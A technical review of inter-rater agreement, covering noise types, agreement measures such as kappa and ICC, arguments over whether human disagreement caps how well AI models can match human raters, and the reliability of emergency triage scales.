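# Disagreement between human raters as a limit on agreement between AI and humans

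## What agreement between raters means and how it is measured

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer when they judge the same cases. In work that depends on judgment, it is usually far from complete. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two men who compare their visits to the same cardiology clinic. Both came in with chest pain during the workday. Although both doctors may be competent, one told his patient it was a muscle strain, while the other referred his patient for an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

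Staff in a clinic like this make three kinds of decision. In triage, they rank the waiting patients by urgency. In escalation, they decide whether to pass a patient to someone with more skill or authority, as in the referral. In approval, they allow or refuse a proposed action, such as the angiogram. Content moderators and security analysts make the same kinds of decision about posts and alerts. An operator here is the person who makes such a decision or supervises an AI agent making it. A rater is anyone who assigns a case to a category or a score, whether at work or in a study.

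If two doctors disagree about a patient, an AI system cannot match both of them. People often make the stronger claim that an AI system cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this the main hypothesis of a study of 1.6 million tweets, which 83 native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, relays advice not to treat human agreement as a hard ceiling. Much of the dispute depends on what the disagreement between raters consists of and what a figure for agreement measures.

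### Three sources of disagreement

The usual vocabulary comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments. Kahneman distinguishes noise, the spread of the errors, from bias, the average error.

A table can show level noise, with a row for each doctor, a column for each patient, and a 1 in the cell if that doctor would refer that patient or a 0 if not. The average of a row is that doctor's level, and the spread of these averages is level noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a similar table for magistrates and bail. If one doctor refers 40% of the patients and another refers 15% of the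 same patients, the second has a higher threshold, meaning a case must seem more severe before that doctor refers the patient. Researchers have measured such thresholds directly in nurses.

Two doctors who each refer 25% of their patients have no level noise between them, but they can still differ in which patients they refer, which is called pattern noise. Dlugos and colleagues imagine a doctor who always sends farmers with chest pain for an angiogram because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from one time to the next. For example, the same doctor, running late at the end of clinic, might dismiss a pain as muscle strain when he would have investigated it that morning.

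These quantities add up as squares. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiotherapy, gives the total as

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, quote the further split of pattern noise² into stable pattern noise² plus occasion noise². Strictly, then, occasion noise is a part of pattern noise. Lists of three kinds, such as the one in a set of slides from the National Academies, keep "pattern noise" for the stable part, which is the handier usage.

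Stable differences between raters can be very large. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) divided up the variance in 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts had given to published biomedical papers, on a three-step scale from good to exceptional. The experts' general severity accounted for 11.5% of the variance. Differences in how individual experts weighted a paper's features, such as a new finding or a technical advance, accounted for 49.5%. The papers and the journals together accounted for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the features at random, the 49.5% fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The 49.5% may still overstate pattern noise, because the experts chose the tags that described the features, and some of the apparent differences in weighting could be differences in tagging.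 Experts had also selected the papers as worth recommending, which leaves less variation in quality to find.

### Why the third source needs repeat ratings

Suppose two doctors each see the same patient once, and only the first refers him. The first may always refer such patients and the second never, or each may refer them about half the time, depending on the hour. With only one answer from each doctor, we can't tell which is true.

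*RAR^2* (2026), a paper about automated judges that grade AI responses as pass or fail, has the algebra, and it carries over to people. Let q be the probability that a given operator flags a given case. The variance of a single verdict is then

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

where the first term is stable difference and the second is wavering. With one verdict per operator and case, only the sum is visible. Two verdicts by the same operator on the same case share the same q, so if they differ, the difference comes from the second term.

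Few studies collect such data. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* lists the missing occasion effect as its main limitation. Separating that effect would have required repeating the whole test on a second day, which was not feasible. Some designs can separate even fewer effects. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, a study of clinicians grading students, different students had different raters, so the analysis could not separate a rater's general strictness from that rater's reaction to a particular student.

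When researchers repeat cases, raters often contradict themselves. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases more than once. Fewer than 10% of the answers flipped on only two cases, while at least 20% flipped on twelve. Agreement between surgeons exceeded 90% on only five cases, and some of the disagreement between them must come from individual surgeons' inconsistency. Mozetič and colleagues had about 15% of their tweets labelled twice, sometimes by the same annotator and sometimes by two different ones, to measure both self-agreement (how often one rater repeats an answer) and inter-rater agreement. Self-agreement was higher in all but one of the datasets where they could compare the two. The method works only if raters don't recognise the repeated case and haven't learned something in between that would justify a new answer.

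### Is all of it noise?

Doherty and colleagues object to the word "noise". Their research tradition uses "judgment policy" for what the book calls stable pattern noise, meaning the consistent part of a person's judgment, which reflects goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy often reflect honest differences of opinion and deserve examination. The doctor's rule about farmers, for example, is a stable way in which he departs from equally qualified colleagues. The rule is expertise if farmers with chest pain really do have more heart disease than other patients, and otherwise it is the after-effect of one bad case. An AI agent that learned from his referrals would pick up the rule either way, and we couldn't tell which it was from his ratings alone, however many we collected.

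Raters who share the same opinion can still be recorded as disagreeing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points to forms that require a single answer when a rater thinks more than one is reasonable. Two raters who would both accept either answer can then pick different ones.

### The measures

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer; with more raters, one averages over the pairs. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. Cohen's κ (kappa), for two raters, corrects for this:

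κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Observed" is percent agreement as a fraction. "Chance" is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer equally often as before but assigned the answers to cases at random. If one rater flags a share *a* of the cases and the other a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

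Fleiss' κ extends this to more than two raters. It calculates observed agreement from all pairs of raters on each case, and chance agreement from each category's share of all ratings. Weighted κ is for ordered categories, such as five levels of urgency, and counts near misses as partial agreement. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between two answers. Quadratic weights use the square of that distance, so a difference of two levels is penalized four times as much as a difference of one.

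Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater has rated only some of the items.

Researchers usually measure agreement on continuous scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters or random error. James distinguishes versions of the ICC that measure absolute agreement from versions that measure consistency. Under consistency, a rater who scores every case ten points above a colleague agrees with that colleague perfectly, so these versions don't count level noise. In an approval queue with a fixed cut-off, those ten points could decide who gets approved. Some versions also describe the average of several raters,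 and these give higher values than the versions for a single rater.

### What rare categories do to κ

If two reviewers see the same 100 cases and disagree on 8 of them, the quality of their agreement depends on how many cases they flag.

| | Each flags 50 | Each flags 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 46 | 1 |
| Only the first flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 46 | 91 |
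| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| κ | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In the right-hand column, chance alone would produce agreement on about 90 cases, which leaves κ very little room to work with.

κ can be low even when raters usually agree, if most of their ratings fall in one category. In *Gold vs. Translation*, a study of whether AI tests translated from English can stand in for tests written in the local language, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators per language judge whether questions required knowledge of a particular culture or region. For Danish, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, yet Fleiss' κ was 0.25, because 277 of the 300 ratings fell in one category. The Norwegian annotators agreed less often, 77% of the time, but had a higher κ of 0.44. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement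 Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how much the balance of answers matters. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly all of them "yes", which gave a κ of 0.18. Changing the agreed answers to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", while leaving the disagreements alone, raised κ to 0.77. If every rater gives every case the same answer, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Critics consider this a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that two raters may both say "yes" most of the time because they correctly see that most cases are "yes", yet κ counts the agreement produced by their skill as chance. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.88 for the Danish labels and 0.91 for the right-hand column of the table.

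But the low κ in that column reflects real disagreement. Of the nine cases that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only one. If a flag means "wake the surgeon" or "block the payment", the two reviewers barely agree about the decision that matters, and their agreement on the 91 cases that neither flagged does little to make up for that. For escalation work, the four counts are more useful than any single coefficient.

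κ values from different settings therefore cannot simply be ranked, even within one field and one classification scheme. *Surgeons agree more on treatment recommendations than on classification*, a study of shoulder fractures, notes that non-displaced fractures made up 85% of cases in the classic 1970 series, 49% in a later population study, and about 30% in its own data. Equally skilled surgeons could get a different κ from each of these groups.

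The verbal grades that often accompany κ depend on the scale used. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents two scales. "Moderate" means 0.41 to 0.60 on Landis and Koch's scale and 0.60 to 0.79 on McHugh's, where 0.50 is "weak". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary. Scales for the ICC also differ. A value of 0.80 is "good" by the Koo and Li guideline in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* and "excellent" by the Cicchetti cutoffs in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*.

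### Agreeing and being right

All of these measures assess reliability (whether raters agree), not validity (whether they are right). James notes that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the cases.

Doherty and colleagues use an equation that shows how two people's judgments can agree with each other more than with the actual outcome. The correlation between their judgments is roughly G × R₁ × R₂, where G is how similar their policies are, and R₁ and R₂ are how consistently each person applies their policy. The correlation between one person's judgments and the outcome is roughly G × Rₑ × R₁, where G is now how closely the person's policy matches the pattern in the world, and Rₑ is how predictable the outcome is. If two doctors have exactly the same policy and each applies it with a consistency of 0.9, their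 judgments correlate at 0.81. If that policy matches the real pattern of heart disease at only 0.3, and Rₑ is 0.8, each doctor's judgments correlate with the outcome at about 0.22.

To judge whether a decision is right, a study needs a reference label, the answer it treats as correct. One person's opinion is a weak basis for that label. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, checked its labels against 197 clips that one listener had judged. Replaying the clips showed that three of the listener's answers were wrong.

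Later outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, are the most independent standard for checking a judgment. They suit what Dlugos and colleagues call predictive judgments, which estimate a true value. Even then, the evidence is often one-sided, because nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A single outcome also depends partly on luck, so a sound decision can end badly. Evaluative judgments, such as how severe a sentence a crime deserves, have no outcome to check against.

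When cases have no right answer, a written protocol can supply one. Doherty and colleagues describe a US truck safety agency whose investigators set different fines for identical violations, depending on the region and the investigator. A written schedule of fines gives each case a right answer, though it can't settle whether the fines are sensible.

The remaining option is an adjudicating panel, because averaging several people's judgments removes much of the occasion noise and many of the idiosyncrasies. In a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job applicants, summarised by Doherty and colleagues, individual consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, and the managers' average judgment reached 0.74. Averaging does not remove errors that the panel members share, however, and the members have to answer before they confer. Sibony warns in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that when the boss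 speaks first, everyone else drifts towards her answer, in which case the panel's label is really one person's judgment.

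## Theory and simulation: does human disagreement cap a model's agreement?

Researchers who train AI systems on human labels have often treated agreement between people as a ceiling on how well the systems can do. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six explicit statements of this claim from papers on language processing, some of them by leading researchers. None of the papers cited a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

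The six statements differ in strength. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim call average agreement an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin write only that it limits "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a weaker claim because noisy labels can hide how good a system is without making it worse.

The stronger version has had practical effects. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes a team that collected a new word-similarity dataset in 2015, partly because systems had reached the level of human agreement on the older datasets. If that level is not a ceiling, researchers could still have made progress using the older datasets.

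Mozetič and colleagues tested whether annotators' agreement with each other limits a classifier's agreement with them, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure both on tweets. Two classifiers fit that pattern as their training data grew. The Polish one peaked at 0.536, just under the annotators' 0.571, and the Slovenian one at 0.459, just under 0.485. However, the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378 where the annotators reached 0.367, and a classifier for tweets about Dow Jones stocks came out slightly ahead of annotators who agreed at 0.438. The researchers argue that agreement below about 0.4 is a poor guide to how hard a task is, which would cover the Bulgarian case. For the stock tweets, they note that annotators had labelled relatively few of them twice, so the human figure was less reliable. Both explanations may be right, but simple arithmetic shows that a classifier can exceed the annotators'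 agreement without any special explanation.

### Why the majority answer beats a typical rater

Suppose that a fraction *p* of raters would say yes to a case, for example to escalating a patient. Two random raters agree if both say yes or both say no, which has probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A model that always gives the more common answer agrees with a random rater with probability

max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

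which is the majority share. It is never smaller than the first quantity, because *p*² + (1 − *p*)² is an average of *p* and 1 − *p* (with *p* and 1 − *p* as the weights), and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. In plainer terms, a random rater is sometimes in the minority, and then most colleagues disagree with her. The model is never in the minority.

Suppose raters are unanimous on 60% of cases and split 70/30 on the other 40%. On the split cases, two random raters agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random rater 70% of the time. Over all cases, two raters agree 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 83.2% of the time, and the model agrees with a rater 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 88% of the time. No model can do better than this, so disagreement between raters does cap a model's agreement, but the cap is higher than the raters'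 agreement with each other.

The model's advantage on a single case is (1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1), where *m* is the majority share. It is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75/25. If a model's lead on yes/no decisions is much larger than that, it probably comes from a small sample or a comparison with a different group of raters.

A model can gain this advantage in an unhelpful way. If 30% of nurses would escalate each patient in a borderline group, the model that agrees most with the nurses escalates none of them. It matches a random nurse 70% of the time, while two random nurses match each other 58% of the time. κ is zero in both comparisons because neither the nurses nor the model distinguishes one patient from another. And if missing an urgent patient is much worse than escalating needlessly, the 30% may be right to escalate.

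### Published systems above human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for published systems whose scores exceeded human agreement. Most such papers score systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did). Of about 100 papers that the search service retrieved, six reported a total of 20 such systems. The median F1 of these systems was 0.836, and the median human agreement was 0.75.

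Because the search was for counter-examples, the count of 20 does not measure how often this happens. Among the other systems that Boguslav and Cohen analysed, the median F1 was 0.587, well below the median human agreement of 0.765.

In some cases, the comparison also uses F1 for systems but κ for people. This is reasonable for a task like marking disease names in a text, where annotators leave nearly all possible phrases unmarked, so chance agreement is close to zero and κ equals F1. It is less safe for yes/no questions, where κ subtracts a lot of chance agreement and F1 subtracts none. One of the six papers was about detecting lies in trial recordings. The annotators' κ was between 0.01 and 0.20, and people detect deception only slightly better than chance. But whether a witness lied is a matter of fact, so a system that picks up real signs of lying can do better than people who can't agree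 on them.

Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not just noise, because F1 and human agreement correlate strongly across them (0.807). Part of that correlation comes from the selection. If we draw pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep only the pairs in which the second is larger, the two numbers correlate at 0.5. The correlation of 0.513 across all the systems, including those that fell short, is better evidence that systems tend to perform better where human agreement is higher.

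### Simulated raters

Richie and colleagues simulated raters to control how noisy they were and how much they differed. In the simplest version, each case is a single number *x* from a standard normal distribution, and each of two raters says yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Both raters label the same 100 test cases. Each also labels half of a separate set of 1,000 cases, and a logistic regression model learns from the combined labels. Over 100 runs, κ was about 0.35 between the model and the raters, and 0.16 between the two raters.

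In this version, the two raters follow the same rule and disagree only because each applies it inconsistently. They could equally be one person labeling the test cases twice, so a person's self-agreement does not cap a model's agreement either.

The raters then got different thresholds, so that one said yes more readily than the other. The model's lead grew as the thresholds moved apart, despite the contradictory training labels. It learned a threshold between the two, which put it closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

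Richie and colleagues also varied how consistent the raters were, added noise to the model's answers in half of the simulations, and gave the raters a second cue, hidden from the model, with up to half the weight of the visible one. The model did better than the raters in 46 of the 54 combinations. One of these was a fairly realistic case in which the raters agreed at a κ of 0.61, had slightly different thresholds and made some use of the hidden cue. The raters did better in the other eight combinations. In seven of those, the model's answers were noisy. In the eighth, the raters were very consistent, shared a threshold and gave the hidden cue half the weight of the visible one.

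That eighth combination could well occur in operational work. Triage nurses may agree about a patient because they can all see that he is grey and sweating, and a model that has only the written notes can't match them. The majority-share argument assumes the model can work out the majority answer from the information it has. If it can't, people may well agree with each other more than the model agrees with them.

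The simulated model also learned equally from both raters and was scored on its average agreement with them. An agent that learns from one operator has no second threshold to average with. The training experiments examine this case directly.

Even in these simulations, models tended to perform better in runs where the raters agreed more (a correlation of 0.48). Richie and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why people believe in the ceiling. In earlier work on clinical text, quoted in *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, Roberts and colleagues had described agreement between annotators as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is", not an upper bound.

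Low agreement between people does not always indicate that a model will do badly. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compares human agreement with a language model's accuracy on 17 categorical variables. The model did no worse on the variables where people agreed less. This is weak evidence because there were only 17 variables, but it is what we might see if people disagreed because of careless slips, since the task need not then be hard for a model.

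### Scores instead of categories

When raters give scores on a continuous scale, a model's correlation with a single rater is limited to the square root of the correlation between two equivalent raters. This result assumes that each score is a true value (the average that a very large number of raters would give) plus a random error. If the two raters correlate at *r*, then *r* is the share of the variance in a rater's scores that comes from the true values. A model that predicts the true values exactly will correlate with a single rater at √*r*, and no model can do better unless it can predict the rater's errors. So if two raters correlate at 0.49, a model could correlate with either of them at up to 0.70.

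Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the limit without assuming that all cases are equally hard to rate. The best possible predictor gives the expected rating for each item, and its correlation with the observed average ratings is

√(variance of the expected ratings / variance of the observed averages)

Two separate rating exercises on the same items should correlate at the square of this number. Cumlin checked the prediction by splitting four datasets of speech, film and music ratings in half. With different raters in each half, the predicted correlation for films was 0.734 and the actual one was 0.728. The worst match was for a speech dataset, with a predicted correlation of 0.258 and an actual one of 0.297. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, so the check would miss any bias that the whole pool shares. Cumlin suggests using the method only with at least 50 items and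 three ratings for each.

Data from a speaking test give a more direct check, because 80 raters scored the same samples. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on average. The square root of that is 0.627, close to the observed correlation of 0.621 between single raters and the 80-rater consensus. A perfect model could correlate with the consensus at about 0.99. A model that reached 0.80 would be far better than a typical rater but still well below that limit, and the paper warns against confusing the two standards.

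The limit depends heavily on how many ratings go into the reference label. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* ratings as *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one rating. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe a street looked in an image, and the estimated reliability of one rating was 0.138. The highest correlation any model could reach was about 0.37 against a single rating, 0.78 against the average of ten and 0.87 against the average of twenty, so the same model could double its score if researchers collected more ratings.

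Noise in the model lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the limit as the square root of the human ratings' reliability multiplied by the model's reliability. It measures the model's reliability by training the same model ten times and comparing the predictions. An AI agent that gives different answers when rerun on the same case would lose agreement in the same way.

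These formulas usually treat raters as interchangeable. *SCRIBE* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable there because a different random group of participants rated each item. But it doesn't fit a team with one strict operator and one lenient one. The formulas would count the strict operator's severity as random error, although a model that learned from her decisions could predict it.

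### Three limits

How far a model's agreement can go thus depends on whom or what we compare it with.

| The model's answers compared with | What sets the limit |
|---|---|
| A random rater | The average majority share |
| One named rater | How consistent that rater is |
| Later outcomes | How predictable the outcomes are from the available information |

The two doctors from earlier refer 40% and 15% of the same patients, so they must disagree about at least a quarter of the patients. But if each doctor is perfectly consistent, one model could match the first on every patient and another could match the second, so their disagreement doesn't limit how well a model can agree with either doctor alone.

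People are not perfectly consistent, and the majority-share arithmetic shows how much this matters if *p* is replaced with *q*, one operator's own chance of saying yes to a case. Suppose she gives the same answer on 82% of repeated yes/no cases. If she has a 90% chance of giving her usual answer on every case, a model could agree with her at most 90% of the time. If she is instead completely steady on 64% of cases and equally likely to say yes or no on the other 36%, the limit is 82%. Other patterns with the same 82% consistency have limits between these two.

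Models may not get close to this limit in practice. In the study by Mozetič and colleagues, a single annotator labelled all of the Croatian tweets with a self-agreement of 0.781, but the classifier reached only 0.590. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models that predict individual annotators' answers do worse on annotators who disagree more with everyone else. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. This may be because such models also learn from other annotators' labels, which helps most with people who resemble the others, or because unusual annotators are less consistent. Repeat labels from the same annotators would help to separate the two explanations.

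Disagreement between people doesn't limit a model's accuracy when it is measured against outcomes. Suppose two raters are each right about 70% of yes/no cases and make their errors independently. They agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This doesn't rule out a model that uses the evidence better and is right 95% of the time. If its errors were also independent of theirs, the model would agree with each rater on only 68% of cases, so anyone who judged it by agreement alone would think it was mediocre.

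### Showing that a model is better than its raters

Often there are no outcomes to check a model against. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) proposes a way to show, using only human labels, that a model is more accurate than the average rater.

Agreement between raters limits how accurate the raters can be, but not how accurate the model can be. If one rater is more likely to be right when another is, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. (That average includes each rater's perfect agreement with herself, which matters little when there are many raters.) In the example above, 58% agreement means that the raters are right at most 76% of the time on average.

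Xu and colleagues then find a minimum for the model's accuracy. They combine the raters' labels, for instance by majority vote, and measure how often the model matches the result. The model's true accuracy is at least this high if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If the model's minimum exceeds the raters' maximum, the model is better than the average rater. They also give a formula for how confident to be in this conclusion with a finite sample.

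They applied the method to a dataset in which five raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that the raters' accuracy was at most 0.879, or 0.904 on the stricter calculation, while the best model's accuracy against the combined labels was 0.919. A model also passed the test on two-category sentiment. No model passed on five-category sentiment, where the best score was 0.591 and the human maximum was 0.660.

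The second assumption is the weak point. Xu and colleagues tested it on images with a known answer, where annotators said which shape appeared most often. When the annotators' majority was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger about 90%. But these models had learned from computer-generated examples, not from the annotators. A model that learns from people's decisions can also learn their shared mistakes. If every operator in a team wrongly dismisses the same kind of alert, an agent that learned to do the same would match their combined label and could pass the test because of that error.

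### Estimating the limit from a few labels

The majority-share limit is easy to calculate if we know how all qualified raters would divide on each case, but in practice a dataset may have about three labels per case. Suppose raters as a whole would split 70/30. Three of them will give the same answer 37% of the time, making the case look unanimous, and will otherwise split two to one. The average majority share in such samples is 79%, not 70%, so the calculated limit is too high.

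*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies how much this matters. Its limit for each case is the lowest possible error against a random rater, which is 1 minus the share of raters who chose the most common answer. It also reports a limit from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory that converts the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, into a minimum error rate. The two limits are the same when there are two possible answers, but Fano's is looser when there are more. For example, if raters have seven categories available and split 70/30 between two of them, the lowest possible error is 30%, but Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only about 13%.

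Inoshita applied several estimation methods to one classifier on GoEmotions, a dataset with an average of 3.4 raters per text. Their estimates of the share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, to 103%, which would mean the classifier is already better than is possible. He treats a figure above 100% as a sign of a problem with the estimate, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that passed all of his checks was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

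Even that figure depends on the raters, their instructions and the text. A different group of raters could have a different majority, and a model with information beyond the text could exceed the limit. Inoshita's correction for careless labelling assumes that each annotator sometimes answers without regard to the text, so an annotator who consistently applies an unusual policy could look careless, and their disagreement could be mistaken for noise.

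### When uncertain labels hide differences in skill

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, are more concerned that disagreement makes weak systems look good. They compare an expert's answers with the majority label and assume that the expert picks the majority answer with a probability equal to the majority share, independently on each case. If every case splits 60/40, the expert will score around 60 out of 100 and has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If every case splits 90/10, she will score around 90. Someone who tosses a coin will score around 50 with either split.

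Their data from chest X-rays fit this pattern. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others were compared with AI models. When judging whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the three radiologists were right 98% of the time if the five had been unanimous, and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%, so an evaluation that used only those X-rays would have missed most of the difference.

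Elangovan and colleagues go further and say that any classifier, human or machine, should expect to score 60% when the split is 60/40. That is true of a rater who behaves like a random member of the panel, but a model that always gives the answer most radiologists would give does better. When the profession is split 60/40, the majority of a five-person panel matches the majority of the whole profession 68% of the time, so the model would score 68%, and more with a larger panel. Elangovan and colleagues also suggest that models in the simulations by Richie and colleagues may have beaten the raters by chance. But the models' lead was an average over 100 runs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

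Their main recommendation, to report results separately for cases with high and low agreement, still holds despite these objections, but it requires more raters than most studies have. If 80% of all radiologists would give the same answer on an X-ray, a panel of five will be unanimous a third of the time, so some contested cases will be counted as high-agreement ones.

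## Same-case rating studies in emergency and intensive care

How closely a model can match clinicians depends on how the clinicians disagree with each other about cases. Researchers usually measure this disagreement by having several clinicians rate the same patient independently. Any difference in their ratings then comes from the clinicians or from what each of them could see and ask.

### Ways of presenting the same patient

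Written scenarios are the cheapest way to run a same-case rating study. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) sent 30 scenarios to ambulance nurses in a Swedish region, and 34 nurses completed the set. Everyone read the same history and vital signs, which makes the comparison fair but removes a source of disagreement, because on a real call one nurse may ask about something that another wouldn't think of. The nurses also couldn't look at the patient and had as much time as they wanted.

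Someone listening to a recorded emergency call can hear the caller's panic and the background noise, but cannot ask any questions that the original operator didn't ask.

Studies of live patients come closest to real work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, had two nurses score the consciousness of each of 875 trauma patients, no more than five minutes apart. This design is hard to arrange, and a patient can get worse even in five minutes. Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh (2020), in *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System*, ruled out double triage in a Malaysian emergency department because it would slow the queue and junior staff would tend to follow their seniors. Instead, senior paramedics rated patients from the notes that junior paramedics had written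 at the triage counter. A second rater who knows only what the first chose to write down may well agree with the first more than one who examines the patient.

It isn't clear whether raters agree more on live patients or on written cases. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, pooled studies of children's triage and found agreement of 0.709 for live patients and 0.740 for written cases. Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi (2019), in *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?*, found higher agreement on live patients.

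Comparing ratings of live patients with ratings from records in a single study can mislead because the mix of patients changes too. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, κ was 0.824 between nurses and experts on 252 live patients, and between 0.634 and 0.725 among three raters working from 20,540 old records. But the experts put 237 of the 252 live patients in the least urgent of four levels and none in the most urgent, so the higher κ depends heavily on how the nurses rated the other 15.

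### The reliability of five-level triage scales

Many emergency departments sort patients into five levels, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The four main scales work differently. The Manchester Triage System uses a flowchart for each kind of complaint. The Canadian scale starts from a list of complaints and sets a target time for seeing a doctor. The American Emergency Severity Index (ESI) uses a single algorithm based partly on how many tests and treatments the patient is likely to need. The Australian scale is mandatory nationwide.

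Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues (2011), in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, reviewed the evidence up to early 2009 on triage of adults and found κ values from 0.2 to 0.9. They rated nine of the ten reliability studies as low quality, mainly because the studies had selected patients or nurses poorly or had not described the selection well enough. They judged the evidence insufficient for every five-level scale. Only an American four-level scale, with a κ of 0.45, had somewhat better evidence.

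For the Canadian triage scale alone, κ ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, but these two values come from quite different exercises. The 0.20 is an unweighted κ from a comparison of standard triage with a computer triage program, and the 0.84 is a weighted κ from ten nurses who rated written scenarios.

Average agreement is higher in later meta-analyses. The Manchester figure in the first row below comes from *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017).

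| Review | What it pooled | Studies | Pooled coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* | Manchester | 7 | 0.751 (0.677–0.810) |
| Pishbin and colleagues | Physicians against nurses, several scales | 12 | 0.756 (0.659–0.828) |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Children, all four scales | 13 | 0.727 (0.650–0.790) |
| | Children, ESI | | 0.810 (0.711–0.877) |
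| | Children, Manchester | | 0.755 (0.522–0.883) |
| | Children, Canadian | | 0.571 (0.372–0.720) |
| | Children, Australian | | 0.25 (0.202–0.297) |

These figures don't establish a ranking of the scales. The children's Manchester value comes from one Dutch study with two subgroups, and the Australian value comes from only three studies. Two studies raised the ESI's unweighted figure from 0.672 to 0.787, which accounts for most of its lead.

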